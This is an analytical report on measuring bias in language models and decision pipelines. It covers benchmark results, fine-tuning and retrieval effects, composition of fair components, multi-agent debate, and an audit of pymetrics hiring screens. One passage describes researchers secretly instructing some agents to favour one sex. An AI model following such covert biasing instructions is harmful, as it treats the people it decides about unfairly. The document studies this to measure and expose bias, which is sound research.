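Knowledge tests can be just as uninformative. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) told four models to answer as a person of a given sex, ethnicity or migrant status, then gave them 1,800 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. Only five of 720 comparisons between identities were statistically significant, and only two remained so after correction for multiple tests. The researchers then had each model advise a user on what salary to request for a job in Denver. Of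 400 comparisons, 111 were significant, when chance would produce about 20. The models often suggested substantially lower salaries to women than to men, and mostly suggested lower salaries to refugees than to expatriates.

The two experiments differed in more than the task. The knowledge test assigned a demographic identity to the model, while the salary test assigned one to the user. An intermediate experiment, in which users gave their own answers to the MMLU questions and the model marked them, suggests that this difference matters. Wherever the results for men and women differed significantly, the model accepted women's answers more often, even when those answers were wrong. The salary test also repeated a single wording 30 times, so some of the differences it found may be specific to that wording. Still, anyone who judged these models by their MMLU scores would not have expected the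 differences in their salary advice.

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 12 datasets from nine areas of use, including medicine, law and hiring. For hiring, it ran an identity-swap test on résumés matched with job descriptions. It gave each model a fairness score on each dataset, from 0 (least fair) to 1 (most fair). The overall score gives a weight of 3 to uses where bias could do severe harm, 2 where the harm would be moderate and 1 where it would be mild. BBQ is one of the datasets, so its scores can be compared with those from the others. The last row of this table is calculated from the published scores.

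| Model | BBQ | Hiring | Clinical questions | Mental health | Legal cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| o4-mini | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Llama 8B | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
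| Llama 3B | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Llama 1B | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Correlation with BBQ | | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.10 | −0.86 |

BBQ predicted bias in applications better here than the RUTEd study would suggest. Models with good BBQ scores also tended to be fairer in hiring and on clinical questions, but most of that pattern comes from the difference between the three small Llama models and the rest. Among the five larger models, both correlations fall to between 0.3 and 0.4. BBQ scores predicted almost nothing about fairness on the mental health task, and on legal cases the models with the worst BBQ scores were the fairest. One possible reason is that small models do about equally badly on every group's legal cases, which keeps the gap between groups small.

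Eight models are too few for precise correlations, and the scores in different columns come from different measures. Mekky and colleagues appear to be wrong that weighting by harm changes the ranking substantially, because their unweighted totals don't match the averages of their own scores. With the correct averages, the weighting only swaps two pairs of models that are next to each other in the ranking.

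A test can understate bias even when it resembles the real task. Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, studied language models that write software for decisions such as who gets credit. Earlier tests used requests for simple rules, such as "if income is above this level, approve". Bui and colleagues also asked for programs that train a machine-learning model, which is closer to how a bank would do it. Both kinds of request listed the attributes the program could use, including sensitive ones like race and useless ones like favourite colour. On average, a given sensitive attribute appeared in about 59% of the simple rules and 88% of the machine-learning programs. Of the 46 combinations of model, dataset and attribute with no detectable use of the attribute, 42 occurred only with simple rules.

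These figures measure how often the models used sensitive attributes, not how often their decisions were unfair. The hospital program that predicted costs left out race and was still unfair, and including race can improve predictions. The researchers say the models made a "deliberate choice" to include sensitive attributes, because they left out most of the useless ones. A simpler explanation is that race often helps predict outcomes in such data and favourite colour doesn't. Even when race improves predictions, using it in a credit decision is usually illegal in the United States, so a developer would want to know that the model does it by default.

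### What happens when developers adapt the model?

Developers often fine-tune a foundation model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for their task. The first research on this used language models far smaller than today's to test whether a bias correction made before fine-tuning lasts through it.

Hate-speech detectors tend to flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim" because they mention a group. Jin and colleagues trained a model on half of a collection of posts with a penalty for relying on the names of groups, then fine-tuned it on the other half without the penalty. It wrongly flagged about 19% of 25,000 harmless New York Times sentences that mention a group, compared with 25% for a model trained in the same two rounds with no penalty in either. Applying the penalty directly in the final training lowered the rate further, to 16%.

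So part of the correction survived, but it made little difference on posts from the original collection. The gap in false positives between posts that mention a group and posts in general was 37 percentage points without the early penalty and 34 with it. Correcting the final model directly cut the gap to 19. Jin and colleagues also report that early corrections carried over to different tasks.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned BERT, another early language model, to guess people's occupations from their biographies and to detect toxic comments. Adding random noise to BERT's representation of words before fine-tuning barely changed the bias of the finished classifiers. The fine-tuning data mattered more. Deleting 75 words that hint at gender reduced bias, though balancing the numbers of men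 and women in each occupation didn't.

The two results conflict less than the title suggests. Random noise isn't a correction, so its failure to reduce bias is weak evidence about whether a targeted correction would work. The base model also mattered in one of Baksi and colleagues' experiments. Deleting every mention of a group from the toxic-comment data reduced bias only when the model had no earlier training. Pretrained BERT apparently kept the associations it had already learned.

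Fine-tuning can also create gaps that a test of the base model would miss. In *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification*, Sun, Zou and colleagues (2025) audited four models trained to match images to text: the general-purpose CLIP and the medical models GLoRIA, MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP. They adapted each to recognise six conditions on chest X-rays, using methods that ranged from training only a new final layer to retraining the whole image encoder. Every method improved accuracy, and full fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the best model, a version of MedCLIP, from 49.4% to 59.6%.

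Fairness generally got worse. The researchers averaged the gaps between men and women in true-positive and false-positive rates. After full fine-tuning, this average rose from 2.3 to 6.8 percentage points for one version of MedCLIP. It fell from 2.9 to 1.4 for GLoRIA, but the other models became less fair. Sun and colleagues had balanced the training images, so no sex or age group outnumbered another.

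The audit tested the model on only about 240 images, a fifth of the roughly 1,200 it used. That is about 20 test images per condition for each sex, so chance could produce a gap of 6.8 points even if the model worked equally well for both. The largest difference was between young men and young women, for whom the model scored 71.1% and 52.0% on a measure that combines precision with the share of cases found. Each of those groups had only about 60 test images, so the margin of error for the difference is probably around 17 points.

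Mehda and colleagues nevertheless suggest, based on this audit, that image-text training embeds bias in the model's internal features, so fine-tuning can't remove it and developers must correct it during pretraining, the model's original training. They call this a strong hypothesis, not a settled result. But the audit doesn't fit the hypothesis well, since GLoRIA became fairer after fine-tuning, and some of the other models had small gaps until fine-tuning widened them.

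Other evidence suggests that the method of adaptation affects bias. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) cites a test of one medical model on pneumonia. Training only a new final layer produced more bias than using the model unchanged, while LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, produced less. In *FairLLaVA*, a fairness constraint during fine-tuning substantially narrowed the gaps between groups in written X-ray reports, with overall quality close to that of the best existing model.

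Correcting the base model can work too. *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) adds a fairness correction to the original image-text training and reports smaller race and gender gaps than comparison models, including after fine-tuning on a tenth of the data. Both results come from the methods' own developers.

### Instructions and documents

A deployer can change how a model treats different groups without retraining it. Most deployers write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with every request. The model's answer depends on everything in its input, so a test without the system prompt measures different behaviour. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chatbot's system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. In hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, adding a real company's details to the prompt was enough to create racial gaps.

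Many products also use retrieval. The software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. If the collection covers some groups better than others, retrieval can create a gap between groups even when the model itself has none.

Suppose a medical chatbot answers 70% of questions correctly without a relevant guideline to read and 90% with one, whether the patient is in group A or group B. Its search finds a relevant guideline for 90% of questions about group A but only 50% of questions about group B.

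- Group A: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%
- Group B: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%

Retrieval has made the chatbot better for everyone but has also created a gap of 8 percentage points. It could just as easily narrow a gap if the collection had good material on a group that the model knows little about. Mehda and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which retrieval left fairness unchanged or made it worse, even where accuracy improved. There is much less evidence on retrieval than on fine-tuning. A deployer who adds documents every week would need to repeat the test regularly.

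### Why test the base model anyway?

A test like BBQ is cheap to run because software can ask and mark thousands of multiple-choice questions without experts or patient records. One set of results is also useful to every customer. The provider is often the only party that can change the training data or retrain the model.

These tests can also reveal gross failures. In HALF, the three models with the lowest BBQ scores were the three least fair in hiring. An employer who used BBQ to draw up a shortlist would have avoided them, but BBQ would have been little help in choosing among the other five. A bad result is therefore a good reason to investigate a model or choose another, but the finished product still needs testing even if the result is good.

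Providers could make their tests more useful by adding common tasks, such as salary advice and résumé screening, and publishing separate results for each group and task. Customers could then see which weaknesses matter for their own use. After adding their own training, instructions and documents, they could test for those weaknesses first.

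## Why can parts that are fair alone make an unfair system?

A model is often only one step in a decision. A job applicant may face a résumé screen, an online test and an interview, each from a different supplier. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that a system can be unfair even if every part is fair when tested alone. They also showed that a part that looks unfair alone can make the whole system fair.

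Most of their results use individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances. For a yes-or-no decision, the rule is:

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Here p(u) and p(v) are two people's chances of a "yes". D(u, v) measures how different the two people are for that decision, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of an interview may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The main practical obstacle to using the definition is that somebody has to decide how far apart any two people are. Dwork and Ilvento assume that the measure already exists.

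### Two tasks competing for one person

Suppose an employer and a household-goods company compete for the only advertising slot on a web page. Ana and Beth are equally qualified for the job, so the employer bids for each of them with probability 0.5. Beth is much more interested in household goods, so the household-goods company bids for Ana with probability 0.2 and for Beth with probability 0.6. Each advertiser is fair by the measure that suits its own task.

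If the household-goods company wins whenever both bid, the women see the job advertisement only when that company stays out:

- Ana: (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4
- Beth: (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2

Two equally qualified people now have unequal chances, which proves the simple case. The gap is 0.2, which is the employer's chance of bidding (0.5) multiplied by the difference between the other company's chances of bidding for each woman (0.4). It disappears only if the employer never bids or the other company is equally likely to bid for both women. Settling ties by a coin toss would shrink the gap to 0.1, because Ana's chance would be 0.45 and Beth's 0.35.

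Dwork and Ilvento extend the proof to any rule for settling ties and almost any two tasks. They prove only that some fair advertisers will produce unfair results together. To gauge how often this might happen, they simulated 100 students who could each receive one invitation, to either a seminar or a free pizza lunch. When the seminar had first pick, 23% of pairs of students had chances of pizza that differed by more than the fairness rule allows, exceeding the limit by an average of 6 percentage points. The effect also occurs in practice. Dwork and Ilvento cite a field study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, in which a gender-neutral campaign for careers in science and technology reached fewer women than men because other advertisers paid more for women's attention.

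### When one approval is enough, or all are needed

A student usually needs a place at only one college. If each of n colleges independently admits a student with probability p, the student's chance of getting at least one place is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose one student has a 0.5 chance at every college and another has a 0.1 chance, and the difference in their abilities exactly justifies that gap of 0.4.

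| Colleges | Stronger student | Weaker student | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

Every college is fair, but the gap in students' chances of getting into at least one college is too large until they apply to nine. The gap never becomes too large if every college gives every student a chance of at least one half. If the chances are 0.9 and 0.5, for example, a second application shrinks the gap from 0.4 to 0.24. Even when every college is fair, students who can afford more application fees have an advantage over equally able students who can't. The formula assumes that colleges decide independently. Extra applications help less if several organisations use the same vendor's model, because they then tend to reject the same people.

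Requiring several approvals can widen a gap too. If one person has a 0.9 chance of passing each of two steps and another has a 0.5 chance, their chances of passing both are 0.81 and 0.25, so the gap grows from 0.4 to 0.56.

The approvals may also be for different things, such as admission and financial aid. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a university that has admitted ten equally able students, two of whom can pay for themselves and eight of whom need help. If the financial aid office has a limited budget and gives everyone the same 50% chance of a full package, both offices have treated the ten students identically, but the two can attend for certain while the other eight have only an even chance.

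### Choosing people for a limited number of places

When places or funds are limited, one person's chance depends on who else applies and in what order. People with friends at a company hear about its vacancies first, and the company may fill them before anyone else applies. A bank may hide applicants' names from its loan officers but still sort the files by surname, so if the money runs out, applicants called Adams will be more likely to get loans than applicants called Zhang.

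An employer that must fill exactly three places and answer each applicant immediately cannot be fair if it controls neither the order nor the number of applicants. It has to accept the first three because there may be no others. A fourth applicant then has no chance, however similar to the first three.

Outside constraints can also make fairness impossible. Suppose 100 applicants to a university can pay full tuition and 500 can't, with the same spread of ability in both groups. The university has 200 places and needs half its students to pay full tuition. It must admit all 100 who can pay and only 20% of the others, so some equally able applicants will have very different chances of admission under any selection method.

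*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies decisions that depend on who was selected in the previous step. A company might hire a team and later promote its best performer. If it always puts minority candidates on teams with a more qualified majority candidate, they will rarely be promoted, even though similar people had similar chances of being hired and the promotion compared team members fairly. The company may have arranged the teams this way to give every minority employee a mentor. The paper shows that two such steps are enough to produce unfairness of any size.

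### Small gaps multiply

In a process with successive stages, the overall impact ratio is the product of the ratios at each stage. Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and each stage passes 50% of the group A members who reach it and 45% of the group B members. The impact ratio is 0.9 at every stage, above the four-fifths threshold.

| Stage | Left in group A | Left in group B | Overall impact ratio |
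|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 2,025 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 911 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 625 | 410 | 0.66 |

Four suppliers could each show that their stage passes the test, while the employer's whole process fails it. Each of four equal stages would need a ratio of about 0.95 to keep the overall ratio at 0.8 or higher.

The same problem arises with error rates. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) consider a standard that lets qualified people's chances differ only slightly between groups. They show that a pipeline can fail this standard even if every stage meets it. They also identify circumstances in which fair stages guarantee a fair pipeline.

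Multiplying the stages' impact ratios gives the overall ratio only if testers measure each stage on the people who reach it. A supplier that tests its product on a general sample can miss a gap. Suppose a résumé screen and an online test would each pass half of all applicants in each group, so both have an impact ratio of 1. In group A, the same people pass both, so half get through. In group B, the two results are unrelated, so a quarter get through, and the overall ratio is 0.5.

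### Opposite gaps cancel

Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, examined 37 machine-learning pipelines, including one that rates people's credit. That pipeline gave women a good rating 0.5 percentage points more often than men with its two data-preparation steps in place, but 11.7 points less often without them. They traced the shift to a step that keeps only the most informative columns of data. That step turned good ratings into bad ones for 3.6% of men and 1.1% of women. It therefore narrowed the gap by taking good ratings away from a larger share of men, not by giving more to women. Whether that was an improvement depends on whether the people who lost their good ratings were really bad risks.

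A system can also select two groups at equal rates while treating some members of one group unfairly. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job. A written test passes 50% of the men and 40% of the women, and an interview then passes 40% of the remaining men and 50% of the remaining women. The employer hires 200 of each. But if the test wrongly rejects capable women, the higher interview pass rate doesn't help them, because they never reach the interview.

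Under the 1978 US hiring guidelines, federal agencies will usually not examine the separate steps of a hiring process if the whole process has no adverse impact. But in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates for promotion had passed a written test at 68% of the white rate, and the state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court ruled that this overall result was no defence against a claim by Black employees who had failed the test, because the statute protects individuals. This seems right when a step rejects people for reasons unrelated to the job, since equal overall results for groups don't show that those people were treated fairly.

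The case for accepting an offsetting gap is much stronger when it corrects the chances of the same person. The household-goods company leaves the advertising space free 80% of the time for Ana and 40% of the time for Beth. The employer could respond by considering Ana on only half of the occasions when the space is free:

- Ana: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2
- Beth: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

A tester who saw only the employer's model would find that it bids for Beth twice as often as for Ana, who is equally qualified, and might report discrimination. But in the whole system, the two women have equal chances. The unequal bidding makes them equal by lowering Ana's chance from 0.4 to 0.2, without raising Beth's. To equalise their chances without lowering Ana's, the employer would have to bid more often for both women.

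### Which outcome should be judged?

When many decisions combine, a tester has to choose which result to compare. For college admissions, Dwork and Ilvento suggest asking whether a student gets into at least one college, and perhaps whether at least one offers enough financial aid for the student to attend. A student rejected by one college loses little if an equally good one admits them.

The choice of comparison also depends on how much time passes between decisions. Suppose Alice and Bob are similar candidates, and each has a 10% chance of being hired by a company. Once hired, Alice has an 80% chance of promotion and Bob has a 20% chance. Among all applicants, their chances of being both hired and promoted are 8% and 2%, a gap of 6 percentage points. Among people already hired, the gap in their chances of promotion is 60 points. Dwork and colleagues argue that the second comparison may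 matter more when promotion comes long after hiring. When an interview immediately follows a résumé screen, the chances among all applicants may be the better guide.

Even equal average chances can hide a difference. One employee might have a 70% chance of promotion, while the company has already decided whether to promote another, with a 70% chance that it chose to promote them. Both have the same chance before they receive an offer, but afterwards only the first employee's promotion is still uncertain.

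Group averages can also hide differences within a group, and competition for advertising space can make this problem worse. Suppose there are 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, of whom 30 are new mothers. A job advertisement reaches half of the men and half of the women who aren't new mothers, but other companies outbid the employer for every new mother. The advertisement therefore reaches 50 men and 35 women. The employer notices the gap and bids more for women in general, until the advertisement reaches 50 of the 70 other women. It now reaches men and women at the same rate, but it still doesn't reach any new mothers.

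A breakdown by sex would make it look as if the employer had solved the problem. To find the remaining gap, the employer needs data on who has children. It may not have that data, and in some places it cannot legally collect it, even though the competing advertisers can target parents.

Group averages can also make a system look less fair when it isn't. Suppose everyone in group A has a 75% chance of success with each application, while half of group B has a 100% chance and the other half has a 50% chance. Both groups average 75%. After two applications, 94% of group A but only 88% of group B will have succeeded at least once, although the chances of any two people with different odds have moved closer together.

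### How can fair parts make a fair system?

For competing tasks, Dwork and Ilvento's simplest remedy is to pick the task at random before looking at the person. If a coin toss decides which advertiser may bid, Ana and Beth each have a 0.25 chance of seeing the job advertisement. The website can do this without changing either advertiser's model, but the space stays empty whenever the chosen advertiser doesn't bid. In the student simulation, the method lost about half the value of the invitations, or about 40% after the researchers made both models more generous.

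When places are limited, an organisation can shuffle the applicants and assess them one at a time with a fair model until the places are full. If the number of applicants left equals the number of places left, it accepts them all. This preserves individual fairness, but the organisation needs either the complete list of applicants or a random order and a known total.

Dwork and colleagues propose a more flexible approach to hiring followed by promotion or pay decisions. The company first describes the kinds of scoring rule that managers might later use. It then selects teams so that similar people have similar chances of joining each kind of team that would affect their scores. Managers can then choose any rule that fits the description, so the company doesn't have to lock in its pay policy for years.

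Real organisations rarely meet these conditions. An advertising platform that ignored bids would give up revenue. An employer usually doesn't control who hears about a vacancy. An advertiser that wanted to correct for a competitor would need to know how often that competitor claims each person, which is probably a trade secret and could reveal private facts about those people. The people responsible for different steps may not know about each other. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a manager who sets pay without knowing that software had screened the résumés. *From Models to Systems* (2024) describes a similar problem in recommender systems, where the stage that retrieves a shortlist can have little connection to the goals of the stage that chooses what users see.

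All these methods also need parts that are already fair, and therefore a measure of who is similar to whom. An organisation that can't build such parts can still measure the final outcome for each group, which is easier than proving that the outcome will be fair.

### Do the proofs apply to language models and agents?

The warning applies directly to language models. A model that answers "yes" or "no" about a person is a classifier, often a partly random one, so fair results for each model can't guarantee a fair system. The remedies are harder to transfer because they assume that a part gives a person the same chance of a "yes" in every system. A deployer's instructions and documents can change a language model's answer, and so can messages from other models when they work together as agents.

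In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had 20 teams of three language models debate predictions about people's income or credit risk. In one team, the accuracy of each model working alone differed between men and women by 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points. After debate, the gap was 13.3 or 13.6 points, depending on the format. Another team had a smaller gap than any of its members. Debate reduced the accuracy gap by a median of 3% for income and 8% for credit, but in the worst 5% of comparisons the gap grew by at least 38% and 45%, respectively.

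The examples are weaker evidence than they look for the researchers' conclusion that a team's bias can't be predicted from its members. The income test covered 488 people. About a third of that dataset is women, so three changed answers about women could account for the rise from 11.5 to 13.3 points. The paper also reports tenfold increases in bias, but these are relative to individual models, some of which had tiny gaps. Grok 4's precision differed by 2.3 points between the sexes, so a team with a 23-point gap would count as a tenfold increase, even though Gemini 2.5 Flash had a 24-point gap on its own.

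In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted bias by secretly telling some agents to favor one sex in borderline cases when predicting whether students would pass a course. In their most elaborate system, one agent explained patterns in the data, then another agent and a conventional statistical model each made a prediction. If the two predictions disagreed, a third agent acted as judge. The table shows by how many percentage points the instruction to favor women shifted the gap in predicted failure rates on a dataset of 395 students.

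| Model behind the agents | Sum of the shifts with one biased agent at a time | Shift with all three biased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 18.8 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 19.4 | 14.3 |

Wu and colleagues report that biased agents together can produce more bias than the sum of their separate effects, and that the pattern is similar across models. However, their figures show a clear excess only for Gemini 3. The excess for GPT-5.4 is within the margin of error, and the combined effect for the other three models was smaller than the sum. Gemini 3's combined effect was also smaller than the sum in a simpler two-agent system, at 49.7 points against 70.4.

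A plausible explanation for the Gemini 3 result is that a judge with the same bias as the predicting agent fails to correct it. When only the predicting agent is biased, the statistical model often disagrees with it and an unbiased judge can overrule it. Adding the statistical model and the judge cut the effect of a biased predicting agent by 74% on average across the five models. But agents that run on the same foundation model may well share its biases, in which case testing with one biased agent at a time would understate the risk. With Gemini 3, no single biased agent shifted the gap by more than 10.3 points, less than a third of the shift when all three were biased.

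Agents can also restrain each other's bias. In the negotiations in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), agents instructed to follow an ethical framework partly moderated the demographic bias of adversarial counterparts, but did not override it.

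## What did position-by-position testing reveal in a deployed hiring system?

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and colleagues studied a system that screened real job applicants, unlike those experiments with agents, which affected none. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. A single vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications.

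pymetrics did not use a foundation model. It trained small models for particular roles, and each model scored people on how they played a set of computer games. The study matters here because outsiders rarely get to see what a screening system did to real applicants. It also shows how a vendor with many customers can pass a fairness test overall and fail it in individual jobs, which could happen just as easily to the provider of a foundation model.

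### From application to recommendation

1. At least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role play the games.
2. pymetrics trains a model to tell these employees' play from that of random people in its database.
3. Applicants play 12 or 16 games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed.
4. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as "recommend".
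5. The employer receives the recommendations and decides whom to interview.

The models recommended an average of 58.2% of a position's applicants. Each position drew about 2,400 applications on average. The researchers reason that no hiring manager could read the applications that weren't recommended, so they treat "do not recommend" as a rejection.

### Pooled and separate results

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a pooled analysis with the same result.

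But the US guidelines apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested every position for which at least 30 applicants had given their race. A position failed if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They corrected for the number of tests so that, on average, at most 5% of the failing positions would be false alarms.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
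|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions that failed | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| The group's applications to failing positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) |
| Members of the group who applied to at least one | 36,921 (30.7%) | 105,118 (18.5%) |
| Extra recommendations at equal rates | 11,513 | 29,320 |

"Equal rates" in the last row means the rate of the most-recommended racial group for the same position. Dividing 11,513 by 39,986 gives an average gap of 29 percentage points in the positions that failed for Black applicants, and the average for Asian applicants is 25 points. These averages are probably somewhat inflated, because the highest of several groups' rates is usually a little high by chance, but most of the failing positions can't have missed the threshold narrowly.

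An invented example shows how pooling can hide such gaps:

| | Black applicants | Recommended | White applicants | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 800 | 560 (70%) | 200 | 130 (65%) |
| Job 2 | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 400 (50%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 1,000 | 530 (53%) |

For job 2, the system recommends Black applicants at only 0.4 times the rate for White applicants. Pooling the two jobs hides this gap and makes the system seem to favor Black applicants slightly, because most of the Black applicants applied for job 1, where the system recommends most people.

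Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study, gives a similar example, in which a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The real data look less symmetrical. Only four positions failed for White applicants, so pooling seems to have hidden the large gaps mostly by averaging them with small ones, and less by offsetting them with equally large gaps in the other direction.

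Pooling positions can also create a gap between groups when no single position has one. Suppose the system recommends 80% of applicants from every group for job 1 and 30% for job 2. If 800 of 1,000 White applicants choose job 1, 800 of 1,000 Black applicants choose job 2, and the rest of each group chooses the other job, the pooled rates are 70% for White applicants and 40% for Black applicants. The vendor would fail the four-fifths rule even though both groups have the same rate within each job.

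### Occupations and combined groups

Averaging within an occupation also hides most of the failures. The table shows the results for Black applicants in the five largest occupational groups that the researchers could identify. About half of the positions had no occupation code.

| Occupation | Average impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and finance | 0.83 | 115 | 16 |
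| Sales | 0.94 | 64 | 2 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 48 | 8 |
| Office support | 0.83 | 41 | 3 |
| Management | 0.87 | 34 | 5 |

Every average is above 0.8, but one in six computing and mathematics positions failed, compared with one in 32 sales positions. An employer that buys the system to hire programmers would learn little from its results for sales positions.

Differences between men and women were much rarer. Seventeen positions failed for women and one for men.

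When the researchers tested race and gender together, about 44% of Black women's applications went to positions that failed for Black women, and about 35% of Black men's went to positions that failed for Black men, compared with 26% when they tested race alone. But pymetrics recommended 53% of Black women and 52% of Black men, almost the same as the rate for Black applicants as a whole. The failure figures are likely higher because each combined group is measured against the most-recommended combination of race and gender, and splitting the groups tends to raise the highest rate. So the larger percentages are not evidence that the models treated Black women worse than Black men.

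### Where might the gaps come from?

Applicants never gave the models their name, race or age, and the study contains no causal evidence. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guesses that behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race (interview with Smith, 2026, in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*). One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and Bana points out that someone in poverty may approach risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. Bana also notes that the models learn from an employer's current staff, who may not be very diverse.

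An earlier audit of pymetrics supports the first part of this guess. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) compared 64 measurements of play between every pair of racial groups. They found significant differences in 17.5% of the comparisons using one statistical test and 33.4% using another. Differences between men and women were more common, at 29.7% and 46.9%, yet few positions failed the four-fifths rule for either sex. Differences in play therefore don't have to produce uneven recommendations, because the result also depends on which measurements a model uses and who applies.

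### The audit that pymetrics passed

Wilson and colleagues audited pymetrics in the summer of 2020, and the company passed. They read the source code and the records of seven completed customer projects, and had the full data for one of them, so the audit was more thorough than checking a pooled average.

pymetrics told them that it tested every model before use on a reference group, typically of more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each racial group. The model had to pass the four-fifths rule at two thresholds. If no model passed, the company would not deploy one. The auditors confirmed that the code carried out this test correctly and that the models did not use demographic data as an input. They also fed the software distorted data about an employer's staff to see whether a biased model could slip through, and none did. Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist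 from uploading an untested model, but the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there. The auditors took some sensible precautions. The money went to Northeastern University as a grant and arrived before they delivered their findings, they kept their tests secret from the company, and they retained the right to publish bad results. They state that pymetrics staff did not alter the methods or results.

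The audit and the later study can both be right, because a model may pass a bias test on a reference group and fail it on the people who apply for a particular job. Suppose a model recommends everyone who plays cautiously. In the reference group, 50% of Black players and 55% of White players do so, a ratio of 0.91. If 30% of the Black applicants and 60% of the White applicants for one job play cautiously, the same model produces a ratio of 0.5.

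Wilson and colleagues warned that the reference group might not resemble real applicants. They were partly reassured because pymetrics said it retested deployed models on actual applicants and replaced any that failed, but they did not audit the retesting. Bommasani and colleagues found many failures among actual applicants, which suggests that the retesting was too weak or too slow. But their totals cover four years, so pymetrics may have later caught and replaced some of the failing models.

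The audit also did not cover combined demographic groups or whether the games predict job performance. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, which examines early audits of this kind, concludes that auditing will not produce accountability on its own.

pymetrics has not publicly answered the new findings. Its owner, Harver, did not respond to requests for comment, according to both Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, and the Financial Times' *AI tools lead to ‘clear racial disparities’ in job hiring*. The nearest thing to a defence is an earlier white paper, in which pymetrics (2023) states that it proactively removes bias from each algorithm to comply with federal rules. The company does deserve credit for sharing its data under an agreement that let the researchers publish whatever they found.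 Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

### Rejected by every employer

When many employers use one vendor, the same people may be turned away everywhere. In the simplest case, two employers use the same model, so someone who applies to both gets the same score twice. The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company, though few people applied to two companies that used the same model.

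More often, the models differ but use the same evidence. pymetrics stores an applicant's results for 330 days and reuses them for any other position it screens. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

To judge whether these rates are high, the researchers calculated what would happen if each position's decision were independent of the others. The chance of being rejected everywhere is then the product of the positions' rejection rates. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, which is the average, the results would be:

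- Four applications: 0.418⁴ = 3%
- Ten applications: 0.418¹⁰ = 0.02%

The researchers based the baseline on each position's own rejection rate instead of the average. The observed rate was significantly above this baseline for every number of applications.

The 4% figure for ten applications received the most attention, but it amounts to only about 21 people, because just 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions. About 84% applied to only one. The figure for four applications is much more reliable because it covers 35,712 people.

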